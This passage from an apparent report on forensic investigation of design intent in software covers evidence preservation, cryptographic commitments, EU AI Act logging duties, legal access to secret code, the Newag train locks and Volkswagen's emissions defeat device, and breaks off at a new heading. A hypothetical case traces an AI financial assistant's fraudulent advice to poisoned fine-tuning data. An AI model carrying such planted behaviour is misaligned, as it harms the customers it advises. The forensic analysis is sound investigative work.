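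The people first affected by the harm have trouble getting the evidence at either end of the list. The evidence at the top is lost unless somebody arranged to capture it, and the company that built the model keeps the evidence at the bottom. An overcharged customer of the pharmacy, for example, has only a receipt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the injured party to get.

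### One hypothetical incident, three investigators

Dehghantanha and Homayoun take their invented case of the AI financial assistant that pushed a fraudulent product and trace it through three separate investigations.

The advisory firm copies its logs, instructions, customer histories and retrieval store, and the record of the automatic checks meant to block improper transactions. It hashes and timestamps the copies. When it replays the incident, it finds that the suspicious document in the retrieval store does not produce the bad advice by itself, and that the checks ran as configured. These findings support a medium-confidence conclusion about how the incident unfolded.

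The provider preserves the weights and the data it used for fine-tuning, a later round of training that adapts a model to a particular job. It traces the bad advice to poisoned examples, which somebody planted in that data to corrupt the model, and in this case the finding is treated as high confidence. The regulator can save only transcripts and the version numbers it was given, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The regulator's imitation of the model shows that the harmful advice was systematic, but not whether the model or the material fed to it was the cause, so the regulator's confidence is low.

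The firm's final report grades each claim accordingly. This is good practice, but the grades reflect access, which does not guarantee reliability. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that methods that trace a behaviour back to training data are often approximate and hard for anyone else to reproduce. The provider also has an interest in blaming a saboteur, and the regulator cannot check the provider's finding. The firm found that the checks "ran as configured", but they may still have failed because someone configured them to let too much through. Investigators looking into intent would want to find whoever chose those settings.

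### What to record before anything goes wrong

*Forensic readiness* means arranging in advance for a system to leave usable evidence, because logging that starts after an incident can't capture what led to it. For each decision, a firm would need to log the full input, the output, the settings and any action the system took. If a program makes random choices, it can generate them all from one starting number, called a seed, and anyone who has the seed can repeat the same choices later.

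A log is of limited use if nobody knows which version of the system it describes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for *version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped record tying a behaviour to the exact model, settings and data that produced it. At the pharmacy, it might show that model 4.1 quoted $35 for insulin at 10:02 on 14 January, with the ceiling set at 1.50 and the customer listed as housebound. The record needs to be verifiable because a vendor can already report a version number, but outsiders cannot check it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count attestation among the tools that investigators still lack.

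Logs and version records show what ran, but an investigator needs the design history to learn why the system was built that way. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) lists the questions this history should answer: who decided the requirements and how, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and whether a harmful outcome would have followed from any of the alternatives or only some. The last question is especially useful for establishing intent. If the pharmacy's engineers had a second design that earned nearly as much without overcharging housebound customers, and the file shows they rejected it, the overcharge looks more like a choice.

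The tests and their results belong in the same file. Programmers often treat tests as the most up-to-date description of what software should do, and some write the tests before the program. A test for whether any price exceeds a set ceiling is good evidence that the team meant the ceiling to hold. If somebody deleted that test a week before launch, the investigator will want to know who did it and why.

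### Cryptographic commitments

A firm might refuse to publish its pricing model, for fair commercial reasons, and still need to prove years later that it has not altered the file. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose *cryptographic commitments*, which work like a sealed envelope left with a third party. A simple version uses a hash:

1. The pharmacy takes the file it wants to fix in time, such as the model with all its settings, and generates a long random number called the opening key.
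2. It computes the commitment from both: commitment = hash(opening key, file). The result is a short string, however large the file.
3. It publishes the string somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or an official gazette.
4. If a court later orders disclosure, the pharmacy hands over the file and the key. The investigator repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published string.

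If the strings match, the pharmacy had exactly this file by the date of publication. It cannot have changed the ceiling since, because no practical computation could find another file and key that yield the same string. The random key keeps the string from revealing anything about the file. Without a key, a rival who knew everything in the file except the ceiling could try 1.01, 1.02 and so on until a string matched.

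A commitment alone does not prove that the pharmacy used the file. It could commit to a harsh program and a mild one on the same day, run the harsh one, and later open only the mild one. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues have the decision-maker publish separate commitments to the rule, the inputs and the outcome of each decision, along with a *zero-knowledge proof*. This mathematical proof lets anyone check that the rule gives that outcome for those inputs, without revealing the rule or the customer's data. If the customer can also see that the committed outcome matches the receipt, the pharmacy can no longer swap programs afterwards. But such proofs can take a lot of computing, and they do not show that the inputs were true. If the pharmacy wrongly listed a customer as housebound, the proof would still be valid.

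Kroll and colleagues want to ensure what they call procedural regularity, which means that a decision-maker fixes a rule in advance and applies it to everyone. Their summary for a law blog, also called *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), presents this as a basis for investigating whether a system discriminates, but does not claim that it settles the question. A program containing the line that charges housebound customers 40 percent more would pass every one of these checks.

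Commitments can still help establish intent by fixing dates. A rule committed before a customer's first order cannot have been written to target that customer. If the pharmacy committed to its test reports as it produced them, it could not later pretend that the report on housebound customers arrived after the launch, though the commitment would not show whether the manager read it. A firm can also lose the key needed to open a commitment, or turn out to have committed to nonsense. Everyone can then see that something is wrong, but not what the committed record should have contained.

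### Whether inscrutability is a choice

Kroll believes that people who call algorithms inscrutable are usually blaming machinery for decisions that people made. Any firm that deploys a system has judged it good enough for some purpose, and an investigator can demand the firm's reasons even if nobody can follow the system's calculations. If a team trained a model on whatever data was available, without deciding what the model should capture, Kroll regards the resulting inscrutability as the team's choice, "perhaps one born of laziness". Because computers are deterministic, Kroll also attributes any failure to repeat results to poor engineering, and calls it malpractice where repeatability matters.

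The experiment with the Feynman question partly supports this. When researchers at Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers came out identical. So the variation was avoidable, but the repeatable version was slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do what the standard version did in 26. "Malpractice" still seems harsh, since many engineers wrongly thought the variation came from chips finishing their work in an unpredictable order.

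One objection to Kroll is that documents cannot explain what training produced. A file on the pharmacy's program might record every meeting and dataset but never mention housebound customers. Kroll concedes that it is generally hard to understand how learned systems work, and answers that their makers should measure what the systems do. ProPublica's journalists did this for COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether an arrested person will be arrested again. They found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll points out that this gap follows mathematically from local arrest rates and the designers' requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. A design document could have included that requirement without revealing the gap.

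For an inquiry into design intent, Kroll is right about the main point, because records can show what people wanted and knew even if they cannot explain how a model reached a price. The argument is weaker in practice. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll asserts that information about design decisions is "always available", but also admits that poorly documented development is "remarkably common". If a firm kept poor records, knowing that it should have kept better ones does little to help an investigator.

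### What the EU's AI Act requires now

Law can make some of these records compulsory. The European Union's AI Act does so mainly for high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Most of those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

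| Duty | Who owes it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic event logs (Article 12); keep documentation and logs (Articles 18 and 19) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident (Article 26) | Firms that use high-risk systems | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents to the authorities (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally since 2 August 2026, but see below |
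| Track, document and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones | Since 2 August 2025 |

Article 73, on incident reporting, takes effect on 2 August 2026 but probably has little to apply to before December 2027. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, starts every provision on the August date except those it lists, and Article 73 is not listed. But Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing when lawmakers had reached only a provisional deal, included incident reporting among the delayed duties.

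The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A firm with an older system therefore has a reason to describe every change as minor, and lawyers will probably argue about whether retraining a model on new data changes its design.

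In the hypothetical financial case, the provider might already have to document the incident under Article 55 of the AI Act if its model is among the most capable, but the Act does not yet require the advisory firm to keep a log. Financial firms must report major computer incidents under a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that, for these firms, only incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory lending, would also require a report under the AI Act. Steering clients toward a fraudulent product might not require one.

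### Whether firms will write less down

A firm that knows its records may end up in court has a motive to keep fewer of them. The European Commission has tried to ease this fear for incident reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing. This offers firms limited reassurance, because a report can still show a claimant where to look for evidence.

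The penalties for missing evidence can make the problem worse. Under American federal rules, a court may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them and meant to deprive its opponent of them. The rule covers only records that once existed, so a firm that never kept a log is safer than one that kept a log and deleted it.

A general duty to keep logs removes that advantage and makes a missing log more informative. Suppose that without any duty, 40 percent of firms that meant no harm and 20 percent of firms that meant harm keep full logs. The likelihood ratio for a missing log is then 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3, which is nearly useless. If a duty raises the figures to 95 and 50 percent, the ratio becomes 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10. The numbers are invented, but the ratio will rise whenever firms that meant no harm comply with the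 duty more reliably than firms that meant harm.

A duty of this kind cannot compel candour. A regulator can require the pharmacy to log every price, but cannot make an engineer write down that the program seems to be gouging people who can't leave home. Lawyers may advise staff to raise such worries by telephone, and the warnings most useful for proving knowledge would be the first to disappear from the record. This would hurt honest firms too. Maxime Boonen, the programmer in the Singapore case, had to explain in court why he had chosen a price of 10 bitcoin, and the judges believed him. An engineer who raised the pharmacy's ceiling to 1.50 for a good reason, but was told not to write the reason down, would have only their memory as evidence.

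## Getting access to secret code

Preserved code and records don't help an outsider who has no right to see them. A customer who overpaid for insulin may know that the pharmacy kept the pricing program it used in January but still be unable to see it.

There are four ways to get access to secret code. The owner can hand it over, a regulator can demand it under a statute, a court can order the owner to show it to the opposing party, or someone can take apart a copy of the product. The times below are rough, and a determined owner can make the regulatory and court routes take longer.

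| Route | What the investigator gets | Usual time | What the owner can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Whatever the owner picks, often a summary or part of the code | Days to weeks | Anything |
| Regulator's powers | Documents, answers and test results, and sometimes code | Weeks to months, longer if the firm goes to court | Confidential legal advice, and anything outside the regulator's remit |
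| Court-ordered discovery | Source code, its version history and emails | Months to years | Confidential legal advice, and whatever the judge finds irrelevant or too burdensome |
| Reverse engineering | Compiled code and a partial reconstruction of the source | Weeks to months | Anything that is not in the product, such as software on the owner's servers |

### Choosing a route

Voluntary disclosure is the quickest way to get secret code, but the least reliable. In March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code that chooses which posts its users see. Readers soon found variables in it that recorded whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. The company said the variables only gathered statistics, and removed them. It had withheld the model's weights and training data, so outsiders could not work out how the system would rank a given post.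 An owner who volunteers code also chooses which version to show, so an investigator should ask for proof that this version is the one that ran.

A regulator can compel answers, but it may be allowed to demand source code only as a last resort. Under Article 74 of the EU's AI Act, an authority can require the source code of a high-risk system only if it needs the code to check compliance and has found tests and documents insufficient. This power will have little use until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents and written answers before suing. If the firm refuses, the Commission has to ask a court to enforce the demand. Regulators must usually keep trade secrets confidential, so the overcharged customer might learn the regulator's conclusion without seeing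 the code.

Discovery gives the broadest access, because it covers emails and version history as well as the program, but a court may dismiss the case before discovery begins. If the case goes ahead, the judge normally issues a *protective order* limiting who may see the material. Under the model order for patent cases in the federal court covering Silicon Valley, the code is kept in a secured room on a computer with no network connection. The other side's approved experts can search it there but can print only limited portions.

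The terms of a code review can decide whether it is worth doing. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Its maker offered the defence expert a supervised look at the code, with handwritten notes only and liability of $1 million for a leak. The program had about 170,000 lines, and the maker estimated that reading them all at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. An appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order with more workable terms. The maker used its estimate to argue against disclosure, but the estimate also shows why an expert needs to search and run the code, and needs version history and test records to know where to look.

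Investigators can reverse engineer a program without its owner's cooperation if they have a copy of it. This works for cars, trains and phone apps, but the pharmacy's program runs on a server, so its customers have no copy to examine.

A demand to preserve the records, or in a criminal case a search warrant, should come before a friendly request, because the request warns the owner. Reverse engineering can help an investigator use the other routes, since a specific finding about what a program does may keep a lawsuit from being dismissed or persuade a prosecutor to open a case.

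### Trade secrecy as a reason to refuse

A *trade secret* is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A pricing formula easily qualifies. The law protects the owner against theft and misuse, but it does not generally give an absolute right to withhold evidence from a court. A judge weighs the need for the evidence against the damage from disclosure, which a protective order reduces.

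Courts have not always required companies to reveal how their programs work. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison referred to his high-risk scores from COMPAS, the program that predicts rearrest. The maker treated COMPAS's weighting of inputs as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score he was unable to examine. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information about him that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also required future reports to warn judges that the maker keeps secret how COMPAS weighs each factor.

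Checking a program's inputs is a poor substitute for seeing its rule. A pharmacy customer who confirms that the program correctly lists her as housebound still doesn't know how it uses that fact. Warning a judge that something is hidden also doesn't help anyone find it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a firmer line in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. The credit agency that made the assessment claimed trade secrecy. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. If a firm believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much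 the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

So in the EU the owner no longer decides alone what it can keep secret. But the ruling does not give the customer a right to the source code. The court thought that handing over a complex formula would explain nothing to her, and suggested that a firm might instead tell her how different data would have changed the result. That explanation would be useful to a housebound customer if the right applies to her price, but it may not, because it covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. She would learn little from it about what anybody at the pharmacy wanted. The two cases also rest on different law, an American defendant's right to a fair process and a European consumer's right to data, so the second does not show that an American court would now decide Loomis's case differently.

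### When the firm that used the program does not have the code

A claimant who wins an order against the pharmacy may find that the pharmacy doesn't have the source code. Vendors commonly keep it and supply only compiled code, or let customers use the program over the internet. Volkswagen's engine software, for example, came from its supplier Bosch. The phone company that turned away the Austrian customer also relied on someone else's assessment.

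In American federal courts, a party must produce only what it holds or has the right to obtain. If the pharmacy's contract gives it no right to the source code, the claimant must subpoena the vendor separately, and needs help from a foreign court if the vendor is abroad. Some contracts provide for *escrow*, in which a third party keeps a copy of the source code for the customer. The third party usually releases the copy if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product, and a customer's complaint about prices would probably not be grounds for release.

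The firm that deployed the program still holds part of the evidence: its own settings, the list of features it requested, the tests it ran before accepting the product, and its correspondence with the vendor. These records may be more useful than the code for establishing design intent. From an email asking the vendor to "do more with low-mobility customers", for example, an investigator would learn something that no formula could show. The vendor has its own record of the correspondence, so investigators should request both records and compare them.

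### The Newag trains

In a long-running Polish dispute, outsiders have reverse-engineered a secret program, but official inquiries have not yet established who wrote the disputed part. The Polish manufacturer Newag makes a family of electric trains called Impuls. In 2022 several Impuls trains belonging to Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator, would not move after maintenance at SPS, an independent workshop. A working train coupled to one of them stopped too, according to the railway news site RAILTARGET, and another Impuls then failed in much the same way at a workshop in Szczecin. The trade publication Railway Supply reports that trains in that region that had not yet been sent for repair also began to fail, which made it harder to blame the repairers.

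Lower Silesian Railways had to change its timetable because more than half of its trains were out of service. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but RAILTARGET notes that 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS, which was facing contractual penalties of several thousand zloty a day, hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

Dragon Sector had no source code, so it copied the compiled software from the trains' onboard computers. According to Gizmodo's *How a group of train hackers exposed a right to repair nightmare*, the researchers then used an algorithm to compare the code of working trains with that of disabled ones. This saved them from reading the whole program, because any difference between a working train and a disabled one of the same type could be the cause. *Newag admits*, Michał Woźniak's article for the Polish news outlet OKO.press,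 explains that each controller keeps its software in one memory and the settings that must survive a loss of power in another. On many of the locked trains, the researchers could release the lock by changing certain stored values. They left the software alone because altered software would have needed new certification before the trains could carry passengers.

They reported locks in 24 of the 29 trains they examined. The conditions that set off the locks differed from train to train:

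- The train had spent a certain number of days at an independent workshop, which it detected by GPS. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* describes this condition and the next.
- Somebody had replaced a component with one whose serial number the manufacturer had not approved.
- The train had stood still for 21 days.
- It had travelled a million kilometres, as Krechetov and Savenkova (2024) report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*.
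- The calendar had reached a certain date. One train locked itself every year on 21 November, recovered on 1 December, locked again on 21 December and recovered on 1 January.

An independent workshop had scheduled that last train's maintenance for November 2021. The train locks whenever the month is at least 11 and the day is at least 21. A programmer who wanted it to lock from 21 November onwards would get this odd pattern by testing the month and the day separately. If that is what happened, even the bug suggests that the lock was planned.

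A program that checks for the locations of independent workshops is very strong evidence of intent on somebody's part. Other details bear on who knew about the locks. The researchers found that pressing certain buttons in the cab in sequence cleared a lock, and that a later software update removed this shortcut. Whoever wrote the update probably knew what the buttons were for. *We've not been trained for this*, by three members of the team (Kowalczyk, q3k and Stepniewicz, 2024), adds that train operators told parliamentary hearings they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took the company ten minutes. When Woźniak asked Newag how its technicians did it, the company replied only with a phrase about "diagnostics, verification, and validation".

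Newag denies putting any locks in its trains. In December 2023 it suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software, and in April 2024 its spokesman told Woźniak that the company's source code contained no such function. Newag's white paper, *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), says that its software has always been free of features that make a product age early. Yet Newag accepts in its lawsuit that Dragon Sector installed no modified software. These statements can all be true only if someone else altered several operators' trains before Dragon Sector arrived, in a way that happened to send repair work to Newag. That is possible, but it would be strange for a competitor to do this.

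Dragon Sector was working for a company that was paying penalties and had good reason to blame the manufacturer. According to a government reply published by the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, a national cyber-incident team judged the group's technical reports credible. That helps, but it is weaker confirmation than repeating the analysis would be. Reverse engineering also can't easily establish who wrote the locks, because compiled code seldom identifies its author. Newag's version history should show whether the locks were ever in its source code and, if so, who added them, but only the company or somebody with the power to compel it can produce that history.

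Authorities with such powers have been slow. SPS complained to the competition authority in autumn 2022. The researchers went public in December 2023 after seeing little progress for a year, Gizmodo reports. A year later, Kowalczyk and colleagues counted six official investigations, two of them criminal. In February 2025 a deputy justice minister told parliament that the evidence prosecutors in Kraków had gathered so far did not justify one possible charge, endangering people or property on a large scale (Myrcha, 2025). Their investigation was still open.

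Newag itself sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw for copyright infringement. Woźniak puts the claim at almost 6 million zloty, about €1.4 million. Hackaday's *38C3* (2024) mentions several lawsuits and a claim of defamation, while Kowalczyk and colleagues describe the second complaint as unfair competition. SPS was preparing a counterclaim for the trains' downtime. At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, Newag asked for the whole trial to be held in private, but the judge refused. According to reports from July 2025, Newag was still suing the researchers.

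### Whether an investigator may decompile a program

Decompiling a program normally requires the copyright owner's permission. EU law makes exceptions, and the Court of Justice explained one in *Top System* (C-13/20, 2021). Selor, the Belgian government's recruitment office, had decompiled part of a program that Top System had written for it, in order to switch off a faulty function. The court held that a lawful purchaser may decompile all or part of a program to correct errors that affect how it works, and that disabling a function can count as a correction. The purchaser may do only what the correction requires. A contract can regulate how errors are fixed, for example by requiring the vendor to fix them, but it cannot rule out correction altogether.

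Newag argues that this exception does not protect Dragon Sector. The researchers changed a stored value but not the software, so Newag says they corrected no error and did not need to decompile anything. Woźniak replies that nobody could have known which value to change without first understanding the program. This seems right about whether decompiling was necessary.

Newag's point about errors is harder to answer, because if somebody put the locks in on purpose, the software did what its programmer meant it to do and in that sense had no error. The better reading is that an error is whatever stops the purchaser from using the program for its intended purpose, which for a train is carrying passengers. Otherwise a manufacturer could avoid the exception by sabotaging its products, while one that had merely been careless would have to allow decompilation. It is also uncertain whether the exception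 covers SPS and the researchers, who were only contractors for Lower Silesian Railways, the purchaser of the trains. And because the exception exists so that people can repair software, someone who decompiles a program purely to find out what its makers intended cannot count on it.

An English court read the same exception much more narrowly in 2025, in *IBM v LzLabs*. LzLabs, a software company, wanted to sell a substitute for the IBM software that runs large business computers called mainframes. Its affiliate Winsopia took out an IBM licence and used it to help develop the substitute, partly by disassembling and decompiling IBM's programs. Jones Day's *UK Court Rules on Reverse Engineering of Mainframe Software* explains that the defendants relied on the error-correction exception, among others. The judge held that the licence prohibited reverse engineering and that this term overrode the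 permission to correct errors. The court ordered a payment of £20 million towards IBM's costs, and suspended its ban on selling the LzLabs product until any appeal.

An English operator whose licence forbids decompiling would take a serious risk by doing what Dragon Sector did. A judge might feel more sympathy for a railway whose trains will not run than for LzLabs, which was building a rival product, but the reasoning about the licence does not depend on motive. English courts also need not follow *Top System*, which was decided after Brexit took effect. The operator could still observe, study and test the program while running it normally, because a contract cannot take that right away, although the judge in *LzLabs* interpreted this exception strictly too.

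American law is more permissive in some respects. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court held that copying and disassembling a console maker's software to learn how to make compatible games was fair use, which copyright law permits. Licence terms and the federal ban on breaking digital locks can still restrict reverse engineering. Anyone planning to reverse engineer a product should read its licence first and record every step, because the owner's lawyers may later ask about each one.

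### The French investigation of X

Nobody outside X can decompile its recommendation algorithm, because it runs on the company's own servers, so French prosecutors have tried to force the company to hand it over. *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X* (Morales, 2026) reports that they began looking into the platform in early 2025 after complaints from members of parliament, partly on suspicion that the algorithm was biased. In July 2025, X said the authorities had asked for the algorithm and for real-time data on all posts, so that outside experts could analyse them. Both were relevant because what a recommendation system shows depends on the available posts as well as on its code. X refused, saying that it had a legal right to do so, that the experts were biased against it, and that the investigation served a political agenda.

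In February 2026 police searched X's Paris office with help from Europol, the EU's police agency, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). By then the case also covered sexual deepfakes made by Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear. On 7 May they handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports. If Musk, Yaccarino or the companies ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation. Musk has denied the original accusations.

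The judges had apparently not issued a warrant for Musk by late August. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, reports that the head of the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section was still calling for one in a forthcoming book. No public account establishes that the investigators have obtained the algorithm, or what they took from the Paris office. A search of a national office can turn up emails and contracts, but the code and weights may be on servers in another country. A warrant for Musk would put pressure on him but would not itself produce the code or the weights.

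In January 2025, the European Commission instead asked X for internal documents on its recommendation system and any recent changes to it, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It gave X about a month to comply and ordered it to keep its records of further changes until the end of the year. This was a better way to establish design intent than requesting a copy of the algorithm, because records of changes could show what X altered, when, and the reasons given at the time. A copy would show how X ranked posts on the day it was made.

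## Reading hand-written code for its purpose

Once investigators have a program, they can look for places where it treats one situation differently from another. The pharmacy's line about housebound customers was one example. A far more elaborate one was in Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software kept the emission controls working during official tests and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators call such a function a *defeat device*.

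The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen in September 2015, but few technical details were public until 2017, when Contag, Li and colleagues explained how the device worked in *How They Did It*. They had no source code, so they used compiled code, much of it from Volkswagen's website for repair shops, and *function sheets*, which are diagrams of what each part of the software does. The sheets came from Bosch, which made the engine computer. They are not meant for the public, but car enthusiasts trade them online for help tuning engines.

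The engine computer's calibration settings control how much exhaust gas the engine takes back in. Recirculating more exhaust produces less nitrogen oxide but more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. Contag and colleagues cite a New York State lawsuit alleging that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. So the company had a reason to want less recirculation on the road.

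### The acoustic condition

The device depends on a single value that Bosch's function sheets call the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen. When the value is 1, the engine runs cleanly enough to pass a test. When it is 0, the engine uses its road settings. Simplified, and with plainer names, the main logic is:

```
when the engine starts:
    if temperatures and air pressure are within limits:
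        acoustic_condition = 1

while the car is being driven:
    for each pair of curves:
        if distance < lower_curve(time) or distance > upper_curve(time):
            mark this pair as left
    if every pair is marked as left:
        acoustic_condition = 0
```

The start-up checks cover the temperature of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure. In one version, each temperature had to be between −50 and 140°C and the pressure at least 795 hectopascals, the normal pressure about 2,000 metres above sea level. Almost any car starting almost anywhere would pass, so the checks hardly distinguish a laboratory from a driveway. Engine software also has many good reasons to check temperatures, so these checks are almost no evidence of intent.

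The curves are much more revealing. In an official test, the car stands on rollers while its wheels follow a published schedule of speeds, so anyone can work out in advance how far it should have "travelled" by each second. The American city test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. Each pair of curves gives the shortest and longest distances that the software accepts at each moment as consistent with a test.

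Suppose a car's computer stores seven pairs of curves, and the driver goes straight onto a motorway, covering 10 km in the first five minutes. The computer starts its clock when the car first exceeds a set speed. At 300 seconds, it looks up the limits in all seven pairs. If the highest upper limit is 8 km, the car has left every pair, and the acoustic condition changes to 0. A driver in town might leave the pairs one at a time, falling behind the motorway test in the first minute and getting ahead of the slowest urban test ten minutes later. Once the car has left a pair, the computer keeps that pair marked as left, even if the car's distance later falls between the curves again. The condition can return to 1 only when the engine next starts, so the rest of the trip uses the road settings.

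The software had two simpler ways to leave clean mode. One was a timer that began when the driver first pressed the accelerator past a certain point, and the other was a count of engine revolutions. The curves first appear in a version from May 2007.

Contag and colleagues plotted the curves against official tests and found that several pairs closely followed a test. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for this. Someone who wanted a quieter engine might need to know its temperature, speed or load, but would have no reason to check whether the car had covered the distance in an American regulator's test schedule. The likelihood ratio must be very high, as it was for the pharmacy's line of code.

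The kind of error the software is more likely to make also suggests a purpose. If it mistakes an ordinary drive for a test, the car produces some extra soot, but if it mistakes a test for an ordinary drive, the car may fail and the company cannot sell it. The software protects against this more expensive mistake by starting every trip in clean mode and leaving it only after ruling out every test.

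So whoever chose the curves meant the computer to recognise tests. The curves don't show who that was or that the car pollutes more, because recognising a test harms nobody unless something else depends on the result. To complete the case, Contag and colleagues traced the acoustic condition to the places where the software uses it, and found that it selects between two sets of values for fuel injection and for exhaust recirculation.

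### How the device changed

Function sheets from several years show how the device developed. They cover different models of the engine computer, so the table is a rough history, not a complete record of one product.

| Date of function sheet | Pairs of curves | What the condition could affect |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | 0 | Fuel injection and the fuel rail |
| May 2007 | 5 | Fuel injection |
| February 2008 | 5 | Fuel injection, air supply (including exhaust recirculation) and the particulate filter |
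| January 2009 | 7 | Nine subsystems, including all the functions above |

*Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017), a press release from UC San Diego, where some of the researchers worked, calls the "acoustic" label a euphemism. That is fair for the later versions. In 2005, however, the condition had no curves and affected only the fuel supply. Injection timing does affect how loudly a diesel engine knocks, so whoever first chose the name may have meant it honestly.

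The history therefore proves more than any single version. A programmer can copy an old function into a new product without thinking about it, but someone had to decide to add five test schedules to a noise control, connect it to the particulate filter and then add two more schedules. Each of those decisions probably left a request or a message that an investigator can look for.

A later change is even harder to explain innocently. Four firmware images (complete copies of a device's software and settings) for the Volkswagen Passat, apparently released on 3 December 2014, had ten pairs of curves. Three of the pairs were loose, and one was so loose that ten different official tests fitted inside it. A car on an ordinary trip could easily stay within such wide limits and so remain in clean mode. The same images dealt with this by adding a check that ignored the three loose pairs if the driver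 turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees from the centre for over a second. Nobody needs to steer during an official test, because the car stays in place on rollers.

By then, California's air regulator had begun to investigate Volkswagen's emissions. *Software Defined Emissions*, the summary of a talk at a congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, also describes Volkswagen changing its test detection while the EPA was investigating. If the people who ordered the steering check knew about these inquiries, the check is strong evidence that they acted deliberately. The code can't establish whether they knew, and somebody may have requested the check months before it was released.

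### Searching hundreds of versions

Contag and colleagues wanted to know how widely Volkswagen had used the device, and they could not read hundreds of firmware images by hand. They wrote a tool called CurveDiff that uses *static analysis*, which means examining a program without running it. Running engine firmware outside a car is difficult because the software expects signals from a real engine. The tool works in four steps:

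1. It converts the compiled code into readable instructions and finds the standard function that reads a value off a curve. Engine software uses this function constantly, so finding it means nothing yet.
2. It groups together the places where the software looks up the same input, such as the time since the engine started, on different curves.
3. It keeps the pairs whose two results the software compares with the same third value, such as the distance covered. Such a pair checks whether that value lies between a lower and an upper limit.
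4. It extracts the two curves and checks whether any official test fits between them. It ignores the last tenth of each test, because some curves end early, when a change in emissions would probably go unnoticed.

The tool's result is hard to dispute because it doesn't depend on what anyone called the function. If an engineer renamed the acoustic condition, two curves that enclose an American city test would still enclose it. The tool takes less than two minutes per image on average.

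The researchers collected 963 firmware images, and CurveDiff successfully analysed 924 of them. It found the device in 406, or 44 percent. In 333 of these, at least one pair of curves was active. In the other 73, somebody had switched the detection off by setting every pair to values that no trip could satisfy. The acoustic condition was connected to exhaust recirculation in at least 268 images, and in 247 of those the researchers confirmed from the settings that it affected recirculation.

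These figures are counts of files rather than of cars or decisions. The sample consists of the files that the repair website and the enthusiasts had, so 44 percent is not the share of all Volkswagen diesel software that contained the device. The 406 images also share much of their code, so counting each one as separate evidence of intent would repeat the error of counting the pharmacy's customers one by one.

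The survey is more useful for ruling out a lone culprit. One engineer might add a function to one release unnoticed, but keeping it in more than a dozen models for eight years takes many people. Some of them, though, may never have known what a curve labelled "acoustic" was for.

The curves may remain in a file after the car has stopped cheating. The survey found them in images dated as late as October 2016, a year after the EPA's accusation. Somebody repairing the software might have left the detection in place but made the test and road settings the same. An investigator therefore has to check what the detection changes in each version.

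### Fiat's timer

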